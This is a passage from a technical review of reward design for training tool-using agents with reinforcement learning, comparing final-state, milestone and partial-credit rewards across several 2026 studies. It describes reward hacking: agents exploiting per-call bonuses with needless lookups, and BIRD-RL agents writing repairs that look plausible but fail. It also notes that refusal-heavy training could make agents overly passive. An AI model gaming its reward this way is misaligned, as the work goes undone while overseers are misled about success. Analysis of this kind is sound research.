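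The researchers chose each model's learning rate from three options and mention that some settings did badly on multi-turn benchmarks. If they used those benchmarks to choose the rates, the gains are somewhat inflated. The gains also varied by domain. Granite improved on telecom and on airline tasks, where its score rose from 8.0% to 22.0%, but its retail score fell slightly.

The poor results for imitation are compatible with those of Laskar and colleagues, who found it the best way to learn a dataset's calls, because the two groups measured different things. Imitation can teach an agent to reproduce the next recorded call without preparing it for a live conversation, in which the customer and the tools respond to the agent's own actions. PROVE's agents practised in such conversations, so their advantage on τ²-bench may come from that practice as much as from the reward. Training the same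 agents in the same simulated services with a reward for the final state would help to separate the two effects.

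## Training experiments that reward final states, milestones or a mixture

Rewarding the final state requires working tools, a record of the correct end state and a clean copy of the data for every run. The agent can learn from this reward with GRPO only if it sometimes succeeds. Several research groups have therefore supplemented the final-state check with other signals, such as a small reward for each working call, a score for matching calls, or partial credit for failed runs.

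### When almost every run fails

Fan and colleagues trained a voice agent in SpeechGym using τ²-bench's score as the reward, which requires the correct final state and any other conditions the task sets. The agent is Qwen3-Omni, an open model with 30 billion parameters that understands and produces speech, and a frozen copy of it plays the customer. Speech makes the tasks much harder. The untrained agent misheard a name, number or other value in 32% of its spoken runs, but misread one in only 2% of runs when the same tasks were in text. One wrong digit in an order number is enough to fail the check.

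GRPO learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same task, and the benchmark's score alone rarely produced any. The agent attempted each task four times, and rewards differed within only 16% of these groups. If the agent had the same chance of success on every task, that chance would be about 4%. To create more variation, the researchers added 0.1 to the reward for each tool call that ran successfully and deducted 0.1 for each that failed. Two failed runs could then earn different rewards, and the share of groups with differing rewards rose to 99.6%.

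In theory, this bonus could teach an agent to repeat lookups instead of finishing the task, because every successful lookup earns 0.1, even a repeated one. If we ignore a small discount for later rewards, run A from the worked task earns 1.3, while an agent that makes 14 successful lookups and never texts Dana earns 1.4. SpeechGym's limit of 50 steps easily allows that many lookups. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the bonus isn't potential-based and therefore changes the objective.

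The trained agent nevertheless did much better than the untrained model on τ-Voice, an independent voice version of τ²-bench with different voices, telephone-quality sound and a different simulated customer. Its success rate rose from 24% to 53% overall, from 24% to 62% on airline tasks, from 45% to 73% on retail and from 4% to 24% on telecom. The agent clearly learned more than the quirks of one simulated customer. But τ-Voice uses the same tasks as τ²-bench, and each has a fixed correct result, so the agent may partly have learned which changes particular customers need. The results also include no comparison with a model trained on the benchmark's score alone, so they don't show how much the bonus contributed.

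Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, used partial credit to deal with the same shortage of successes. They trained Qwen3-4B on retail customer service with unreliable tools, which can time out, reject the agent's credentials or return stale data. The reward is

- efficiency × repetition, if the agent completes the task
- 0.3 × (matched calls ÷ required calls) × repetition, if it doesn't.

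Efficiency is 1 for a run of up to 12 steps and then falls by 0.02 per step, to a minimum of 0.3. The repetition factor is 1, 0.5 or 0, and is 0 if the agent makes the same call four or more times. Without the partial credit, 38% of the training tasks would have had no variation in reward.

Under this formula, a failed run can earn at most 0.3, and a completed run earns at least 0.3 unless the agent repeats itself, so the agent can't gain by collecting partial credit instead of finishing. Random failures never hit the same tool more than twice in a row, so an agent that keeps retrying can succeed on its third attempt, before the repetition factor falls to 0. The rule can still be harsh, because an agent that finishes the task but makes the same harmless lookup four times earns nothing.

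Runs in a group can also tie, all passing or all failing, because an agent trained on reference solutions tends to produce nearly the same run every time. Zhong and colleagues addressed this by training the model on both good and bad runs, with a marker in the prompt to indicate which kind follows. During reinforcement learning, they mixed the two markers within each group so that the runs differed, and at test time they used only the marker for good runs. The table gives the success rates on multi-turn conversations from the Berkeley leaderboard.

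| Imitation training | Reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 11.25% | 0% |
| Good runs only | Ordinary GRPO | 48.75% | 35.00% |
| Good runs only | GRPO with markers | 46.25% | 35.00% |
| Good and bad runs, marked | Ordinary GRPO | 73.75% | 46.25% |
| Good and bad runs, marked | GRPO with markers | 85.00% | 48.75% |

Every trained model in the table was trained with the same reward, yet changing only the imitation data raised Qwen's score by 25 points. A comparison of two rewards therefore has to start from the same model, because differences in imitation training may otherwise outweigh the effect of the reward.

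The scores need some caution. The percentages fit a test of 80 conversations, so using the markers during reinforcement learning helped Qwen succeed in nine more conversations and Llama in two more. The training data include reference solutions from the leaderboard, which has four versions of each conversation. If versions of the same conversation were in both the training and test sets, the scores overstate how well the agents would handle new tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 61.25% on this test, presumably without training on this data.

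### Combining the final state with the calls

Zhong and colleagues multiply their check on the final state by their check for the essential calls, which can come in any order, so an agent can't make up for a wrong final state with the right calls, or the reverse. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ENVFACTORY*, instead used a weighted sum:

*R* = *α* × *R*(calls) + (1 − *α*) × *R*(state) − *γ* × *P*(length)

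*R*(calls) measures how well the agent's calls match the reference, *R*(state) tests whether the final databases are equivalent, and *P*(length) penalizes unnecessarily long sequences of calls. The weight *α* determines how much matching the calls matters, and *γ* sets the size of the penalty.

The researchers mix rewards because a task often has several valid runs, and neither the reference calls nor the final state alone can identify them all. For example, independent lookups can come in any order, and an agent can request ten or twenty search results without affecting the outcome. Their software labels arguments whose values don't matter.

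Language models built most of the training environment, which has 85 simulated services with 842 tools. They wrote and tested the services' code and invented the user requests. To produce a reference, a model attempts each request several times, and the software keeps the best attempt and removes its redundant calls. This is far cheaper than paying specialists to write milestones. But the reference calls and the target database come from the same attempt, so combining the two scores doesn't guard against errors in that attempt.

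The next table applies four of these rewards to the runs from the worked task. It uses whole-database equality as the test of success and counts the lookup as an essential call. For the weighted sum, it assumes equal weights, F1 as the matching score and no length penalty. It also assumes that making the same call twice doesn't trigger Bench2Robust's repetition factor.

| Run | SpeechGym | Product of state and calls | Weighted sum | Bench2Robust |
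|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: as in the reference | 1.3 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| B: setting before lookup | 1.3 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| C: repeated lookup | 1.4 | 1 | 0.93 | 1.0 |
| D: failed send, then recovery | 1.2 | 1 | 0.93 | 1.0 |
| E: never sends | 0.2 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.2 |
| F: sends twice | 0.4 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.3 |
| G: guessed number | 1.2 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.0 |
| H: Wi-Fi off and on | 1.5 | 1 | 0.88 | 1.0 |

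All four rewards score the four acceptable runs well above E and F. F1 alone gave C and F the same score, but the weighted sum gives F less than half of C's score because the second text changes the final state.

The guess in run G also fails under the product, because the product requires the lookup. SpeechGym's reward is highest for run H, because the two unnecessary Wi-Fi changes count as two more successful calls. It is the only one of the four that scores run H above run A.

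### Experiments that change only the reward

Xu and colleagues came closest to a direct test of call matching against final-state checking. They kept the length penalty fixed and set *α* to 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1. Setting *α* to 0 removes call matching from the reward, and setting it to 1 removes the final-state check. Both extremes scored lower on the Berkeley leaderboard than *α* = 0.5, which was best at 41.38%. The experiment probably used Qwen3-4B trained by reinforcement learning without prior imitation, because that setup got exactly the same score. Without this training, Qwen3-4B scored 33.50%.

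The researchers conclude that both parts of the reward are necessary. That may be true for this benchmark, but the test favours agents trained on both, because the leaderboard checks the final state and also requires the results of the reference lookups.

The training setup also puts a state-only reward at a disadvantage. Each user turn is a separate training example, and when the user only asks for information, an agent that makes no tool calls still gets the full state score. The length penalty can then make doing nothing the best choice. With equal weights, the agent has a reason to look up the answer, because the matching score counts as much as the state score.

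Matching may also have helped because it gives partial credit, which breaks ties between failed runs. The mixture might therefore have done better even if it were no more accurate as a measure of success. Testing a final-state reward that gives partial credit for the share of correct changes would help separate these explanations. With 800 multi-turn conversations, each score has a standard error of roughly 1.7 points, so small differences between neighbouring weights mean little.

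Results for the mixture on other tests were less consistent. The next table compares untrained models with models that had only reinforcement learning.

| Model | Berkeley multi-turn: untrained | Mixed reward | τ²-bench: untrained | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.75% | 18.33% | 14.67% | 18.28% |
| Qwen3-4B | 33.50% | 41.38% | 25.33% | 24.83% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.25% | 44.35% | 32.33% | 29.08% |

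All three models improved on the Berkeley conversations, but the two larger ones scored slightly lower on τ²-bench. Chance could account for the drops. The reinforcement learning also used only sequences of tool calls, so the agents got no practice talking to customers. When the researchers first trained the models to imitate whole conversations, reinforcement learning raised the 4B model's τ²-bench score from 25.25% to 30.13% and the 8B model's from 32.71% to 33.67%.

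Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, compared a reward for success alone with one that adds milestones. Their agents operate an Android phone by reading screenshots and tapping the screen, so the steps are taps and swipes, not calls to named functions. The method, ADMIRE, works as follows:

1. A language model reads a successful run and lists its milestones, such as "Search button clicked". If a later run finds a better route, the model revises the list.
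2. At each step, a program compares a description of the agent's action with the next milestone on the list. If the meanings are similar enough, the agent has reached that milestone.
3. In a successful run, only the steps that reach a milestone earn milestone credit, so detours add nothing.
4. In a failed run, every step earns credit equal to the share of milestones that the run reached, and steps that reach one earn a bonus.

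This credit is added to the reward for success and shrinks as training goes on. The agent can therefore rely on the milestones early in training, but it gains less and less from pursuing them for their own sake.

ADMIRE's lists have a fixed order, unlike ToolSandbox's graphs. If the list for Dana's text puts the lookup before the change of setting, run B gets credit for the lookup but not for the setting, because the agent changed it too early. The program keeps waiting for that milestone, so it gives no credit for the text either. Run B still earns the reward for success. A task also has no milestones until the agent has completed it once, so the method can't help with tasks the agent never solves.

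The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on AndroidWorld, a set of everyday phone tasks, and also tested them on MobileMiniWob++, which they weren't trained on. The process reward in the table scores individual steps.

| Reward | 3B: AndroidWorld | 3B: MobileMiniWob++ | 7B: AndroidWorld | 7B: MobileMiniWob++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 18.1% | 52.1% | 32.8% | 57.6% |
| Success only | 26.7% | 55.6% | 39.7% | 51.1% |
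| Process | 27.5% | 54.3% | 36.2% | 58.8% |
| Success and milestones | 31.0% | 57.6% | 44.0% | 61.1% |

Milestones gave the best result in all four columns. Rewarding only success also helped on AndroidWorld, but it lowered the 7B model's score on the unfamiliar tasks by 6.5 points. The AndroidWorld percentages fit a set of 116 tasks, so milestones beat success alone by five tasks for each model. Zheng and colleagues report that ADMIRE's gains are statistically significant.

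They also claim that rewarding only success can harm an agent on hard tasks. The agent trained this way scored 9.5%, compared with 14.3% before training and 19.0% with milestones. These percentages fit a group of 21 tasks, of which the agents completed two, three and four. The agent trained only on success therefore completed one task fewer than the untrained agent, which is far too small a difference to support the claim.

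*BIRD-RL* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite result for extra credit when training agents to repair faulty database queries. The agent can run commands on a working copy of the database before it submits a repair. The reward is the share of tests that the repair passes, whatever the agent did beforehand. A repair that passes two of four tests earns 0.5, so the reward already includes partial credit based on results.

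The researchers tried adding up to 0.2 for repairs that passed no tests. The next table shows how many of the benchmark's 500 problems the 7B model then solved completely.

| Extra credit when no test passes | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 44.4% |
| 0.1 if the repair runs, and up to 0.1 for using the right tables and columns | 42.8% |
| Up to 0.2 from a language model that judges the run and the repair | 41.4% |
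| 0.1 if the repair runs, and up to 0.1 for identifying known bugs in the reasoning | 42.0% |

All three additions reduced the number of problems solved, by 8, 15 and 12. Any one of these differences might be due to chance, but the fact that all three are in the same direction is some evidence of a real effect. Qu and colleagues attribute the drops to reward hacking, in which the agent learns to write repairs that look plausible but don't work. The success rates are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it.

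GRPO's scaling may have made the problem worse. When no repair in a group passes a test, one that merely runs can be reinforced as strongly as a correct one would be, despite the cap of 0.2.

Two differences between the experiments probably explain their results. ADMIRE takes its milestones from successful runs, so an agent that reaches one is usually on a route that works. By contrast, a query that runs without an error may be no closer to the right answer than one that fails. ADMIRE also adds milestone credit to an all-or-nothing reward, which leaves more room for improvement, whereas the BIRD-RL tests already distinguish better repairs from worse ones.

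Training on results helped the BIRD-RL agent. Practising on live databases with the test-based reward, the last stage of training, raised its success rate from 40.6% to 44.4%. The score barely changed on ordinary queries (45.8% to 46.1%) but rose from 36.0% to 45.3% on data-management problems. These often require changes to the database, so it helps if the agent can try a change and see its effect.

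Training with final-state rewards used to require a separate copy of the database for each run, which in this experiment would have meant reading and writing 2.94 TiB of data. Qu and colleagues reused copies and reset only those that an agent had changed. Only about 9% of runs changed anything, so the total fell to 236 GiB. The overhead of final-state rewards may therefore be a weaker reason to prefer call matching than it once was.

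### What the agents learned to do

Fan and colleagues examined their agent's τ-Voice runs from before and after training because success rates don't show whether an agent reached the right state sensibly.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a wrong write | 23% | 10% |
| Tasks where the agent got stuck repeating itself | 14% | 5% |
| Recovery after mishearing | 42% | 62% |
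| Agent turns per task | 26 | 24 |
| Tokens per task | 51,195 | 48,398 |

The trained agent sometimes asked callers to spell a name, retried a lookup with a corrected spelling, or searched by a different detail when the first search failed. A final-state check accepts any of these routes. The deduction for failed calls may also have helped, since repeating the same mistake reduces the reward more than trying something else.

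The agent doesn't seem to have exploited the bonus for successful calls. It used 5% fewer tokens, and many unnecessary lookups would probably have increased that number, although neither turns nor tokens count tool calls directly. The reward for finishing may have been large enough to keep the agent focused on the task, or training may have ended before it discovered the loophole. A longer training run would be a useful check.

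Chen and colleagues tested recovery from failing tools on 402 retail tasks that the agent hadn't trained on. During reinforcement learning, the agent's prompt included advice on when to retry, which tools could replace each other and how often recovery had worked before. Training raised the agent's success rate from 20.1% to 26.4% when it was tested without this advice. Its score with reliable tools stayed almost unchanged at about 64%. Giving the advice to the untrained agent helped more, raising its success rate to 36.9%, and the trained agent with the advice reached 40.8%.

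An agent trained with ordinary GRPO, without the advice, was no better at recovery than the untrained model (23.0% against 23.2% on a larger set that included training tasks), so a reward for finishing doesn't seem to be enough to teach recovery. The full method also used progressively harder scenarios, among other changes, so the comparison can't show which part mattered. Each result comes from one training run per model.

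A run with four identical calls earns nothing, but even this penalty didn't reliably prevent repetition. The researchers normally limit how far training can move the model from its starting point. When they removed this limit, training collapsed within 25 to 30 rounds, with a repetition rate above 80%. The penalty probably failed because when every run in a group repeats itself, all of them earn 0, so the reward doesn't favor any run over another.

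Some of the training tasks block one tool and leave an equivalent one available, so the agent has to find another route. It gets the full reward if it completes the task. If it fails, it gets partial credit only for calls that match the reference, so an agent that tried a sensible alternative could earn less than one that kept to the expected route. With extra tools available as alternatives, the agent completed 38.8% of the tasks after training, up from 31.9% before. The improvement was about the same without the extra tools, so it doesn't show that the agent became better at switching tools in particular.

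In other training tasks, every route is blocked, and the agent should stop and pass the customer to a person. Stopping earns no credit for task completion under the benchmark's score. Chen and colleagues chose not to add a reward for stopping because it might teach the agent to give up too soon. They therefore don't claim that their agent learned from the reward when to stop. Their partial credit doesn't help, because on an impossible task the agent can earn it only by making the reference's calls.

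τ²-bench can reward restraint, because in some tasks the correct response is to refuse and the target database is the same as the starting one. An agent that gives in to an insistent customer and issues an unauthorised refund then fails. This may be why wrong writes became less common in SpeechGym, even though each one that ran successfully earned the bonus of 0.1. But the database comparison can't distinguish an agent that refuses because it has checked the policy from one that does nothing because it is confused. Training on many such tasks could therefore make an agent too passive, unless other tasks require it to act.
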